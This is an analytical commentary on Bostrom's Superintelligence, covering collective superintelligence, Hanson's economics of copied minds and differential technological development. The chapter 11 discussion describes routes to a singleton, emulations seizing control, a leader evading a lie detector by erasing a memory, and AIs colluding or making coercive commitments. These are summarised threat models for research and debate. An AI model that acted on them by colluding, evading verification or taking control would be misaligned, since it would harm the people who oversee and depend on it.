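3. So anything that one form can eventually achieve, the others can eventually achieve as well.

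Bostrom adds that present-day humanity belongs in the same class if we can build a superintelligence. But any of the three forms would create the others much sooner than we could create the first superintelligence.

The first step is the doubtful one, because Bostrom himself thinks there may be problems that a quality superintelligence can solve and no crowd of ordinary minds can. If designing a quality superintelligence is one of those problems, a crowd will never build one, and its indirect reach is smaller. In chapter 3, Bostrom denies this but gives little argument. Still, natural selection produced the human brain without any understanding, which is some reason to think an enormous group could do something similar by trial and error, even if none of its members fully understood the result.

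Bostrom's claim about indirect reach also covers only what is eventually possible. A group of a billion ordinary minds might be much easier to notice, slow down or bargain with than a single brilliant one, even if both could achieve the same things in a thousand years. But if the claim is right, Bostrom doesn't much need to predict which form will come first, and he doesn't try to for most of the book.

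### Can an organization be superintelligent?

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". He expressly excluded companies and the scientific community because they weren't intellects and were worse than a human brain at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

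By 2014 Bostrom had changed his mind about both organizations and wisdom. He illustrates the first change with MegaEarth (p. 56), a planet with today's technology and a million times as many people. If one person in every 10 billion were a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. New ideas would appear very quickly, and the whole civilization would count as a collective superintelligence, although everyone in it was human.

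A collective superintelligence needn't be wise (p. 55). Bostrom describes an organization of well-coordinated experts who can run almost any business and invent almost any technology but fail to take precautions against existential risks. The organization grows explosively for a short time and then collapses.

No organization that exists today is a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because it would have to vastly outperform every current system, including current groups. He says that a 50% larger world population wouldn't come close (p. 55). In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they can do things that no individual can. Weyl and Bostrom could agree on every fact about corporations and still disagree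 about whether they are superintelligent, because Weyl compares them with a person and Bostrom compares them with the best that groups can do now.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* found it odd that Bostrom's threshold for superintelligence changes over time. The human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and Bostrom accepts that we might already be close to superintelligent by the standards of that time. The commenter wrote that if something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, one would expect something similar when an organization reaches it.

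Another commenter replied that Bostrom is really interested in something other than humanity that could overpower humanity. Walmart and South Korea can do far more than any living person, but neither is about to become invincible. This explains why the bar for superintelligence moves, since whether a system can overpower people depends on how capable those people are.

It doesn't explain why organizations shouldn't have an intelligence explosion of their own. A company can use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and as the first commenter noted, the usual arguments for an explosion don't seem to apply only to software. The best reply comes from Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds (pp. 60–61). A company has to train each new employee, whereas software can copy itself, with all its skills, as many times as the hardware allows. Every hour, a billion copies of an AI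 could pool what they had learned. Programmers can also change a program's workings directly, which nobody can do with a company's employees.

The Institute usually pictured a superintelligence as a single agent with great power to steer the future. The paperclip maximiser, for instance, is always one machine. But Yudkowsky's concept of an optimization process never required a single mind, since it included natural selection. His 2013 paper on intelligence explosions used the word "agencies" rather than "agents" to include well-coordinated groups. It also had separate sections on the returns on brain size, speed and population. These roughly match the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book, published a year later, though a bigger brain is only one way for a mind to be better in quality.

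Collective superintelligence is therefore a real change from Bostrom's earlier view, but only a difference of emphasis from the Institute's. Bostrom uses the idea in chapter 4 (p. 72), where he points out that once someone has human-level software, they can increase its collective intelligence simply by running more copies on more computers. A project could then have a superintelligence even if none of its programs was cleverer than a person. He returns to groups of copied minds in the chapter on multipolar outcomes.

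However, the label is rarely used for organizations of people. Bostrom gives networks and organizations only a few pages. He mentions lie detectors and prediction markets as examples of what might improve them, but never returns to these as a serious route to superintelligence. Later interest in the idea has also been about AI. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a short reference entry, repeats Bostrom's definition and recommends "AGIs as collectives", a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

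### Would more minds help?

In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace questions whether "collective" belongs on the list. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Working in a group looks like a way of getting those improvements rather than a separate kind of improvement. Groups also lose time communicating, and they can work only on tasks that divide into parts. Ten people searching the internet for one fact will find it only a little sooner than one person would, while one person thinking ten times faster will find it ten times sooner. So a comparable fast mind should be able to do anything a group can, at least as well.

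Groups have varied knowledge and approaches, but Grace suggests that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another. This seems right, but collective superintelligence is still a useful category in practice. Anyone with money can rent more computers and run more copies of a program, while nobody can buy a version that runs a million times faster. If the number of copies is the easiest thing to increase, it is worth knowing how much adding copies achieves.

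Phil Goetz, another commenter, objected that the 700,000 Einsteins might not achieve much. He pointed out that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, and that Athens produced Aristotle with perhaps a few hundred intellectuals. Goetz had counted important advances in science and technology on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about the same factor, so total output had stayed flat. He thought the scientific community can pay attention to only a limited number of discoveries, however many scientists it has.

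Others thought the easy discoveries had run out. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, were fairly simple. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers, wiring them in exact positions and destroying the surface they sat on. The physicist also asked whether anyone believed that science would move just as fast today with as few scientists as it had in the 1700s.

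If attention is the limit, most of MegaEarth's 700,000 geniuses will go unread, and the planet may not be much more inventive than ours. If discoveries are getting harder, MegaEarth should still progress much faster than we do, because it has a million times as many people working on the same problems. We can't tell from Goetz's count which explanation is true, because output per scientist would fall under both. Another commenter pointed out that Goetz had picked Athens and Newton's England because they had geniuses, which makes small populations look more productive than they were.

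People at the Institute knew about this problem. In the least dramatic of three scenarios in his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann doing only slightly more work than one, because the easy discoveries are gone. He argued for a much more explosive scenario, but he didn't assume extra minds would automatically be useful.

### Teams of AIs

The collective category is useful but limited, as a hypothetical team of AIs shows. Suppose mathematicians have published a proof thousands of pages long, and a company assigns dozens of AI agents to rewrite it in a form that a computer can check.

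Bostrom expected groups to excel at this kind of work (p. 54), because people can divide it into parts and check each part separately. Each step of a proof rests on earlier ones, as in the 10,000-day problem, but here the mathematicians have already written the steps down. One agent can therefore assume that an earlier result is true and start on a later one while another agent checks the earlier one. Without an existing proof to follow, the team would find the work much harder to divide.

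Even if the team finished in a few weeks, it wouldn't be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires vastly better performance in many fields. Its success also wouldn't show that it could solve problems nobody knows how to split into parts. That success would come partly from speed, since software can work faster than people and doesn't sleep.

Bostrom expected teams of copies to have an advantage over teams of people. A "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with the same goal, would avoid the coordination problems that come from people wanting different things (pp. 60–61). That may be true, but agents with the same goal can still each assume that another is doing the checking.

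Suppose one agent working on the proof copies a definition incorrectly. The computer may accept everything the others build on it, because each step follows correctly from the wrong definition. If every agent assumes that another has checked the definition against the original, the mistake will survive, even though none of them wanted it. Making the agents smarter might not help much, but changing how they are organized, by giving one of them the job of checking definitions, probably would.

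## Multipolar outcomes and Hanson's economics of copied minds

Most of *Superintelligence* is about one AI that gets ahead of everyone else. In chapter 11, Bostrom asks what would happen if there were several superintelligent powers and none could control the rest. This is the most likely place for the book to depart from the Institute's views. Bostrom starts with a scenario in which regulation is light, property rights are strong and cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly, and he credits Robin Hanson with pioneering work on it (p. 160). He chose this scenario because standard economics makes it the easiest to analyse, not because he thought it was the most likely (p. 286).

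### A doubling every two weeks

The two-week doubling time at the start of the book comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), in which Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world production over two million years. He treated history as a series of growth modes, long periods of steady doubling that each end when a faster kind of growth takes over. To guess at the next mode, he assumed that the doubling time would shrink by about the same factor as before:

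| Change | Old doubling time | New doubling time | Speedup | Next doubling time, if the speedup repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 224,000 years | 909 years | 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 years | 6.3 years | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

Another estimate, based on the earlier change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, gives 2.1 weeks. Bostrom rounds both estimates to two weeks.

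At that rate, the economy would double 26 times in a year and end the year 67 million times larger. It probably couldn't keep growing that fast all year. In Hanson's model, hunting and farming each lasted seven to nine doublings, and eight two-week doublings would take less than four months.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. Hanson also tried a model with four growth modes since the first humans instead of three, and it fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%. In that model, the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The oldest data are also rough guesses at prehistoric populations. Hanson writes in the paper's abstract only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century, and Bostrom places little weight on it. The economics of chapter 11 concerns what happens when people can copy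 workers, and it doesn't depend on the forecast.

### Horses and wages

Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive. Cars and tractors then replaced horses, and their number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s (p. 161). Bostrom thinks something similar could happen to human workers. Machines have mostly raised wages so far, because they help people produce more. But an employer who can buy a machine that does everything a worker does would no longer need the worker.

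Hanson had turned this idea into a formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the model, computers at first do only the few jobs in which they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise as computers improve. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can start to fall. Hanson announced an early version on the Extropians' mailing list in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), where he wrote that wages could fall as fast as computer prices.

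Suppose a bookkeeper earns $20 an hour, and a machine that does the same work also costs $20 an hour. If the machine's cost halves every two years, employers will pay a bookkeeper no more than $10 an hour after two years and about 63 cents after ten. Bostrom puts a subsistence income at about $400 a year (p. 261), or 20 cents an hour for someone who works 2,000 hours. The bookkeeper's wage would drop below that in the fourteenth year, and in a rich country it would stop covering the rent long before then.

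A common objection relies on the law of comparative advantage, by which people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. In *Superintelligence 17*, a post for the online reading group, Katja Grace quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who uses this law to argue that people will need to find different jobs but will still have work.

The law of comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Say a machine costs $1 an hour to run and can produce either 100 drawings or 10 meals an hour. Competition pushes the price of a drawing down to 1 cent and the price of a meal to 10 cents. A person who can produce five of either in an hour earns more by cooking, but makes only 50 cents an hour, compared with 5 cents for drawing. If the machine's running cost falls to 10 cents an hour, cooking will pay 5 cents an hour.

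People would do better if machines were scarce. If the number of machines were fixed and all of them were busy drawing, human cooks could charge more for meals. Cheap copying removes that protection until hardware, energy or land runs short. People would then have to compete with the machines' owners for the energy and land they need to grow food.

Cowen has a better argument, which is that rich people will pay for human company. He expects doctors, for example, to become something like therapists, friends and coaches. Bostrom similarly notes that the number of American horses has recovered to nearly 10 million because more people can afford to ride for pleasure (p. 162), and says that newly rich owners of machines might also pay extra for goods made by people.

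Capital owners might need to spend only a small share of their income on human services to keep workers' total earnings from falling. Bostrom gives world income as about $60 trillion, of which workers received roughly 70%, or $42 trillion. If income grew a hundredfold, 0.7% of it would cover the same $42 trillion. But this depends on people still wanting services from humans rather than machines. Bostrom suspects that demand for horses would fall further if people could buy a cheap machine that looked, felt and behaved exactly like one.

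The argument for falling wages is therefore strong for work whose buyers don't care who does it, and much weaker for other work. Later economists have kept the basic mechanism. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo concludes that wages would move towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and that labour's share of income would approach zero, even if people kept some jobs. Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, covers a wide range of other possible effects on growth, wages and labour's share.

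### Who would own the machines?

Unlike horses, people own capital, and Bostrom thinks this could make humanity extremely rich even if nobody earned a wage (pp. 161–162). Owners of capital have long received about 30% of the world's income. If AI counts as capital and does all the work, their share would rise to nearly 100% of a much larger total.

Income would then depend on what people owned beforehand. Even in Denmark and Sweden, 30% of people report debts greater than their assets, and growth in the value of capital would not help people who own none. Some of these people would have a stake through a pension fund, and governments could tax the owners to support the rest. Bostrom calculates (p. 287) that giving seven billion people $90,000 a year would cost $630 trillion, about ten times world income when he wrote. After two more centuries of growth at the twentieth-century rate, it would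 cost only about 3% of world income, and an intelligence explosion could produce that growth much sooner.

Hanson had recommended much the same thing twenty years earlier. *If Uploads Come First* (1994) is about a world where people learn to make brain emulations, which he called "uploads", before they can build AI. He advised readers to invest in mutual funds and property, and to look for ways to sell a share of their future wages. He also wanted governments to tax uploads rather than ban them, and to compensate people who lost out.

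*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), a blog post, disputes the idea that ordinary savers could buy a share of everything. Index funds leave out most start-ups, where the growth may be. New companies in a booming field often need little outside money, so most people never get a chance to invest. A pension fund might own part of one, but middlemen would take part of the returns at each step, and savers would have no control over the company.

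Bostrom also raises the problem that a machine good at both work and investment may earn higher returns than a person who only has money (p. 165). Suppose people own 90% of all capital and earn 10% a year on it, while machines own the rest and earn 20%. After thirty years, people would be about 17 times richer but would own only 40% of the total. Their share would continue to fall towards zero.

This matters because their property may not be safe. An endnote (p. 287) reports a calculation by Carl Shulman. If digital society runs a thousand times faster than ours, someone who hopes to live for another fifty years needs it to respect their property for 50,000 of its own years. Even if the chance of a disastrous upheaval were only 0.01% in each of those years, the person would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding one.

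Redistribution has a similar weakness. Bostrom points out that people, unlike horses, can organize politically (p. 163), but part of their political power comes from being useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, people could slowly lose influence over those institutions without any single AI seizing power. They might then be unable to defend the laws that their wealth would depend on.

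### Copying and the return of poverty

For most of history, whenever people produced more food, the population grew until most people were poor again. Economists call this a Malthusian condition. Since the Industrial Revolution, economies have grown faster than populations. Bostrom thinks digital minds could reverse this, because software can copy itself in minutes (p. 165).

If the economy doubled every two weeks, as in Hanson's estimate, while the population of digital workers doubled every day, then after two weeks 16,384 times as many workers would share an economy only twice as large. Each would have about one eight-thousandth of their former income. Expanding into space wouldn't solve the problem, as a commenter on *Superintelligence 17* noted, because the volume anyone can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow it.

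Such growth requires somebody to want the copies. Hanson explains why somebody would with the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. An investor offers to pay for a copy. She agrees as long as the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, even if it had to borrow money for its own hardware. Then she gets the same offer again. If even a few lawyers think this way, wages for contract law soon fall to about the lowest amount that one of them will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers might then be copies of the same person.

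This could happen without most people's agreement. They would find that they could no longer earn a living as lawyers, for example. Governments could ban copying, but Hanson expected some country to allow it, so without a world government a ban would only delay it.

Property rights might protect some people from poverty. Bostrom imagines clans that each support their own members (p. 165). A clan that multiplies without limit becomes poor, whereas one that grows more slowly than its wealth becomes richer. But if the rich clans have to support everyone else's copies, every clan may end up near subsistence.

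This would make familiar political principles hard to combine. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that many people think everyone should be able to vote, almost everyone should be able to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. If a billionaire can pay for a billion copies of himself, society has to give up one of these principles. On *Superintelligence 18*, the group's next post, another reader suggested giving each family of copies one vote and making the family responsible for its members. Critics asked who would stop aggressive families from taking what the others had, and noted that an authority strong enough to do so would effectively be a singleton.

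In Bostrom's bleakest picture of biological humans, people eke out a living from their savings and take drugs to stunt their growth so that they need less food (p. 166). Grace doesn't find this especially likely. She thinks people would do quite well if they had some investments, kept most of their property and didn't multiply too quickly. This is a fair reply for biological humans, who reproduce slowly, but it doesn't apply to the digital workers.

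### A working life of one day

With emulations, a company that needed another accountant could copy one it already had, and delete the copy when the work was finished. Bostrom thinks many copies might live for only one day of their own time (p. 168). An emulated brain may need sleep, and it could be cheaper to erase a tired worker in the evening and start a fresh copy in the morning. This would suit jobs that don't depend on remembering previous days, such as serving customers in a shop, but not jobs like writing a novel.

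Employers would prepare the saved copy carefully. In Bostrom's example (p. 169), the worker remembers graduating at the top of his class, a restful holiday, a good night's sleep and a rousing speech. He is eager to start. The thought of dying that evening doesn't bother him much, because his employer wouldn't have copied someone who minded.

Much of this comes from *If Uploads Come First*. Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who saw the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Bostrom uses almost the same comparison in an endnote (p. 288), with a partygoer who knows she won't remember the night. Both also mention the Hutterites, a religious community whose large families show how quickly a group that values having children can grow. Hanson also predicted that uploads would give up "frills" that didn't make them more productive in the long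 run.

Hanson and Bostrom disagree about how bad this would be. Hanson argued that total wealth would rise and that almost everyone could be better off. Uploads that became poor by making many copies would evidently prefer many poor copies to one rich one, just as parents choose to have children who cost them money. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he pointed out that people have lived near subsistence for most of human history. In a passage Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 18*, he asked readers not to "disown" these descendants before trying to see life from their point of view.

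Bostrom thinks we can't judge how emulations would feel by imagining ourselves in their position. Their owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whatever mood was most profitable (p. 170). If that were joyful eagerness, the emulations might live in something close to paradise, working in simulated palaces or on beaches. But anxious workers who concentrate on avoiding mistakes might be more profitable. Bostrom describes someone running on a steep treadmill who won't get a break until they die in 49 years (p. 171). He says nobody can rule this out, though he doesn't predict it.

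A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* (evidently Hanson, since a reply addresses him as Robin) objected that low wages are not slavery, because most people in history were poor but didn't live like slaves. He added that emulations would have no pain, hunger or sickness unless they wanted them, and could have luxurious surroundings. Another reader replied that the luxury would last only as long as it didn't distract them from work, because emulations who ignored their surroundings would outcompete the rest.

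Hanson treats a worker's willingness to go on living as evidence that the life is good. This inference makes sense for people whose desires developed in the ordinary way. It is much less convincing if an investor chose the worker from thousands for wanting so little. Bostrom expects investors to select workers this way and produce "voluntary slaves" (p. 167), who would gladly hand back anything they earned above subsistence. Hanson had also predicted this selection, and he warned that someone might use drugs or torture to change uploads' values faster, though he thought ordinary human variety would make this unnecessary.

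### An economy with nobody in it

Hanson stopped his 1994 forecast where people could redesign uploaded minds or split off parts of them, because he found it especially hard to see further. Bostrom goes further, suggesting that an emulation might pay a specialist program to do its arithmetic, then another to choose its words, and eventually a third to make its decisions (p. 172). Emulations that still did these things for themselves would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and would lose out if competition was fierce.

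The remaining society might be a network of programs with no recognisable people and perhaps no consciousness. Bostrom calls this "a Disneyland without children" (p. 173), because there would be economic and technological marvels but nobody to enjoy them. Poor emulations, by contrast, could at least have lives worth living.

Bostrom had already described both of his main worries about competition ten years earlier, in his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution", in scenarios called "The Mindless Outsourcers" and "All-Work-And-No-Fun". He also argued there that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent evolution from eliminating everything people value. The most pessimistic parts of chapter 11 therefore come from Bostrom's own earlier work, although its economics comes largely from Hanson.

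Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a blog post inspired by the passage, contrasts this picture with Hanson's milder view of a similar future. The views differ partly because Hanson mostly describes the period when digital workers are still recognisably human, while Bostrom worries about what will replace them.

Bostrom accepts that music, humour and play have survived evolution so far, but he doubts this will continue (pp. 175–176). Animals play partly to learn, and a program could simply copy a skill. Art and other displays may have evolved partly to show off qualities that are hard to see, as a peacock's tail does. In future, an auditor could check those qualities by inspecting a mind's code. A reader on *Superintelligence 17* asked why men don't already court women with an app from an accountancy firm that vouches for their wealth and fitness. Grace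 suggested that the first man to try it would look weird. The question is a good one, since cheaper ways to prove one's wealth have long existed and haven't replaced display.

It is also unclear how quickly emulations would stop being human. A reviewer of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor thought in 2014 that human brains were already close to the best version of their basic design. The few drugs that make people more productive, such as caffeine, don't change them much, and drugs that greatly alter personality tend to make people less productive. A commenter replied that many small changes can add up, and that continued evolution might produce minds as different from humans as we are from chimpanzees.

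Bostrom doesn't settle this question, and he admits that the best arrangement of mental abilities might turn out to be roughly human (p. 173). But a world without consciousness could arise without emulations gradually changing. If ordinary AI could do the same work more cheaply, companies could skip emulation altogether.

### How many powers could become one

A multipolar world might not stay that way. Bostrom describes several routes from many powers to a singleton (pp. 176–184).

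One is a second transition, such as a move from emulations to far better AI. Suppose two groups of emulations are three days apart and do research a thousand times faster than people. The three-day lead then equals more than eight years of human research. If a breakthrough took the leaders only hours, they could gain a decisive advantage before their rivals caught up. But the rivals would be thinking just as fast, and if spies could also copy discoveries a thousand times faster, the lead would be worth no more than a three-day lead is today. The leaders' advantage therefore depends on how sudden the breakthrough is compared with the general pace of events.

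The first emulations might also be more willing than people to fight for control. Bostrom notes that a retaliatory attack that destroyed nine tenths of their population would be a poor deterrent if they could restore everyone from backups (pp. 177–178).

Another route is through superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. A company might need 1,000 workers in December and 100 in every other month. If its copies refuse deletion, it has to support all 1,000 year-round, which adds up to 12,000 worker-months of upkeep. If the extra workers willingly delete themselves in January, it pays for only 2,100. It would also spend less on supervision, since nobody would be working for their own benefit.

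Copying alone doesn't produce this loyalty. A copy of a selfish man, Bob, will be selfish on its own behalf, not on the original Bob's (p. 289). The members of a superorganism need to share a goal, so whoever creates one must already have solved part of the control problem. A group made from a single template might also lack a rival's range of talents, although its members could train for different jobs.

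Bostrom credits this argument to Shulman's 2010 paper for the Institute, so even in the chapter that owes most to Hanson, a central argument for the return of a singleton comes from the Institute. Shulman also pointed out that a government could make billions of copies of one carefully tested official, assign one to every resident as a loyal observer, and replace each observer with a fresh copy before its opinions changed. This could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent (p. 180).

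The last route is by agreement. Superintelligent powers would gain a great deal from avoiding wars and arms races, but they would need to check that nobody was cheating. A leader could defeat a lie detector by ordering a secret weapons programme and then erasing their own memory of the order (p. 181). The powers might have to create an independent enforcer strong enough to overrule any of them, which would amount to a singleton.

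They might also fail to agree on how to share the gains. An AI that could bind itself irrevocably might announce that it would reject any deal giving it less than 99% (p. 183). Others would then have to choose between 1% and nothing, unless they had already bound themselves to refuse unfair offers. Bostrom hopes a norm of fairness would emerge, but doesn't claim to know that it would. Even successful cooperation among AIs might not be good for people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion among AIs as a danger, along with conflict and failures to coordinate.

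These routes are more convincing as possibilities than as a forecast. The same technology might make treaties easier to monitor and weapons easier to hide, and Bostrom admits that he can't rule out a more fragmented world (p. 178). But he gives good reasons not to assume that a balance of power would last.

### How far this is from the Institute

Yudkowsky paid much less attention to worlds like this, because he expected one AI to pull ahead before they could form. But his essay "Value is Fragile" also applies to them, since it warns that people can't give up control of the future and expect a good result. A market that nobody controls could turn out as badly as a paperclip maximiser. On this point Bostrom is closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson.

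Others connected with the Institute had been discussing emulation economies for years. The Institute's volume of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky includes Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" and "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", as well as two essays on emulations by Shulman. Anyone who read it in 2013 would have found many of this chapter's subjects familiar. Bostrom is more interested than Hanson in what could go wrong. Hanson later developed his side into a book, *The Age of Em*, in which, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he tries to work out how the world will change once people can upload minds.

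The chapter also has a smaller role in the book than its subject might suggest. In *Superintelligence 17*, Grace warns readers not to infer from the little space it gets that most people think a singleton is more likely or more important. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor thought the emulation scenario wasn't really an alternative to the rest of the book, since better-designed AI would eventually replace emulations. Bostrom agrees that the era of human-like emulations would probably be brief (p. 169).

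Bostrom ends the chapter by returning to the problem of keeping a single superintelligent AI safe (p. 184). He concludes that having many powers would leave that problem unsolved and add failures of coordination. The Institute already favoured this conclusion, but Bostrom's argument for it is new. He argues that competition won't make us safe, using much of the same economics that had given Hanson reasons to welcome a world of many competing minds.

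The Bayesian Investor reviewer asked what people could do in a world of many unfriendly AIs to bargain for a place to live, a question Bostrom says little about. Owning property or being useful to one of the AIs might help for a while. But if Bostrom is right that human labour would be worth little, people would need to make most of their bargains before the machines could do without them.

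## Differential technological development and the preferred order of inventions

The emulation economies of chapter 11 could exist only if brain emulation arrived before much better AI did. Governments and funders may have some influence over which comes first, because they choose which research to pay for. In chapter 14, Bostrom asks which order of inventions would be safest and how much anyone can do to bring it about.

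Bostrom starts from the principle of differential technological development (p. 230), which is that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural disasters or other technologies. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects.

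Bostrom named the principle in *Existential Risks* (2002), before he wrote *Superintelligence*, and applied it to biotechnology and nanotechnology. He argued that researchers should work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay new biological weapons for as long as possible. He also argued that engineers should have defences ready before many groups can build self-copying robots the size of bacteria, which he feared could eat up the biosphere.

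### If everything gets invented eventually

In 2002 Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans get violated, and with self-copying robots a single violation could be fatal. But he thought people could still change how fast each technology developed, and perhaps which came first.

Bostrom has a more careful version of this premise, which he calls the "technological completion conjecture" (p. 229). He conjectures that if research doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Scientists sometimes conclude that cutting funding for dangerous research is futile, since someone else will do the work anyway. Bostrom points out that they almost never call it futile when a government offers them more money, although the same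 reasoning applies.

Even if the conjecture is true, policy isn't futile, because it still matters when a technology arrives, who builds it and what else exists by then. The timing of inventions seems somewhat flexible. Paper lanterns were apparently rising on hot air before AD 200, but nobody flew in a balloon until 1783. Wheeled luggage appeared only in the 1970s.

Even with this slack, however, a planner may not be able to control the outcome. Bostrom compares a policy recommendation to a pinball (p. 238). Once it enters politics, people ignore it, distort it or use it for their own purposes, and the result may have little to do with what its author wanted. He replies that a planner can choose whatever does best in the near term, where effects are fairly predictable, and treat everything later as random. This reply supports funding a neglected kind of safety research better than it supports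 delaying one technology for decades so that another can overtake it.

Some people see a technology's danger as a reason to start developing it sooner. Bostrom outlines one such argument from Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology (p. 239). In Drexler's view, society will prepare for a dangerous technology only once a large effort to build it is under way. An effort that starts earlier will take longer to succeed, which leaves more years for preparation, so it should start at once. Bostrom doesn't endorse this sort of reasoning. It exploits people's biases instead of persuading them, and he worries that if everyone did this, nobody could trust what anyone else said.

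### State risks and step risks

The value of a delay depends on what kind of danger people face while they wait (pp. 233–234). A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition. For example, the longer people remain unable to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit them. A step risk comes from making a transition and disappears once the transition is over. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

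If the takeoff is fast, creating superintelligence may be a step risk. The danger would depend on how well people had prepared, and little on whether the takeoff lasted twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. In 2014, Bostrom thought an existential catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely if technology stayed as it was. Ten more years of preparation would therefore add little state risk and might greatly reduce the step risk.

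Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used this distinction to work out when to stop waiting. Let *m* be the state risk per year and *p*(*t*) the step risk if superintelligence arrives after *t* years. The chance of surviving both is

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

The overall chance of survival is highest when the chance of a safe transition, 1 − *p*, is growing each year by a proportion equal to the annual state risk, *m*. Suppose, for illustration, that the state risk is 0.1% a year. If another year of research would cut the step risk, *p*, from 10% to 9.8%, the chance of a safe transition would rise from 90% to 90.2%, a gain of about 0.22%. That is more than the state risk, so people should wait. If the year would cut the step risk only to 9.95%, the gain would be about 0.06%, and they should go ahead. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could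 be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Before or after another dangerous technology

Superintelligence is an awkward case for Bostrom's principle because it is very dangerous but could also protect people from almost every other danger. In 2002 Bostrom concluded that it was desirable to get superintelligence early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help them build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

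Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10% risk. Suppose also that the risk from nanotechnology falls to 1% if people already have a well-behaved superintelligence to help them.

| Order of arrival | Chance of surviving both | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, then nanotechnology | 0.80 × 0.99 = 79.2% | 20.8% |
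| Nanotechnology, then superintelligence | 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% | 28% |
| Nanotechnology, then superintelligence after 20 more years of safety research | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% | 19% |

In the last row, researchers have used the extra years to halve the risk from superintelligence, which makes it slightly better for nanotechnology to come first. The two orders are equally good if the research cuts the risk to 12%. But a state risk of 0.1% a year during the delay would raise the total risk from 19% to about 20.6%, removing nearly all of the advantage.

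By 2014 Bostrom expected delaying superintelligence to help a lot (pp. 231–232). Researchers had only recently recognised the control problem, and most of the best ideas for solving it were less than about ten years old. Some had emerged while he was writing the book. He also saw some hope that people would become better informed and more cooperative over the century. He still saw a case for having superintelligence before nanotechnology, but he now thought superintelligence would probably be safer if it came later.

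### Smarter people and faster computers

Making people smarter would speed up work on both the control problem and AI. If it sped up everything by the same factor, only the dates would change (p. 233). Bostrom tentatively concludes that it would help on balance (pp. 235–236). AI researchers can learn a lot by trial and error, but nobody can practise on an intelligence explosion, so solving the control problem depends more on insight. Smarter people would also be more likely to notice that the problem exists.

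He would give a different answer for a danger that people learn to handle only through long experience. For instance, if nations needed another century of living together to give up war, faster technological progress would leave them less time to learn.

Bostrom thinks faster computers would be mostly bad (pp. 240–241). They would bring AI sooner and make it easier to build by brute force, without much understanding of how it works. They could also leave more spare computing power for a sudden takeoff. This is another change of mind, since in 2002 he listed information technology among the things worth pursuing "as vigorously as possible". He admits that people probably can't do much about the speed of hardware progress, but he thinks it is still useful to know whether faster progress would be good or bad (p. 242), because someone may later find a way to influence it.

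### Should people promote emulation?

Emulation is the book's main example of how hard it can be to choose an order. Bostrom considers three reasons to think it safer than AI: we know roughly what human minds can do, an emulation might keep human motives, and the takeoff might be slower (pp. 242–243).

None of these is very reassuring. Knowing what a person can do doesn't tell us how a copy modified to be smarter will behave. People can be selfish and cruel, and even a kind person might not stay kind if given a chance to take over the world. A slower takeoff would give people more time to correct mistakes, but it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely.

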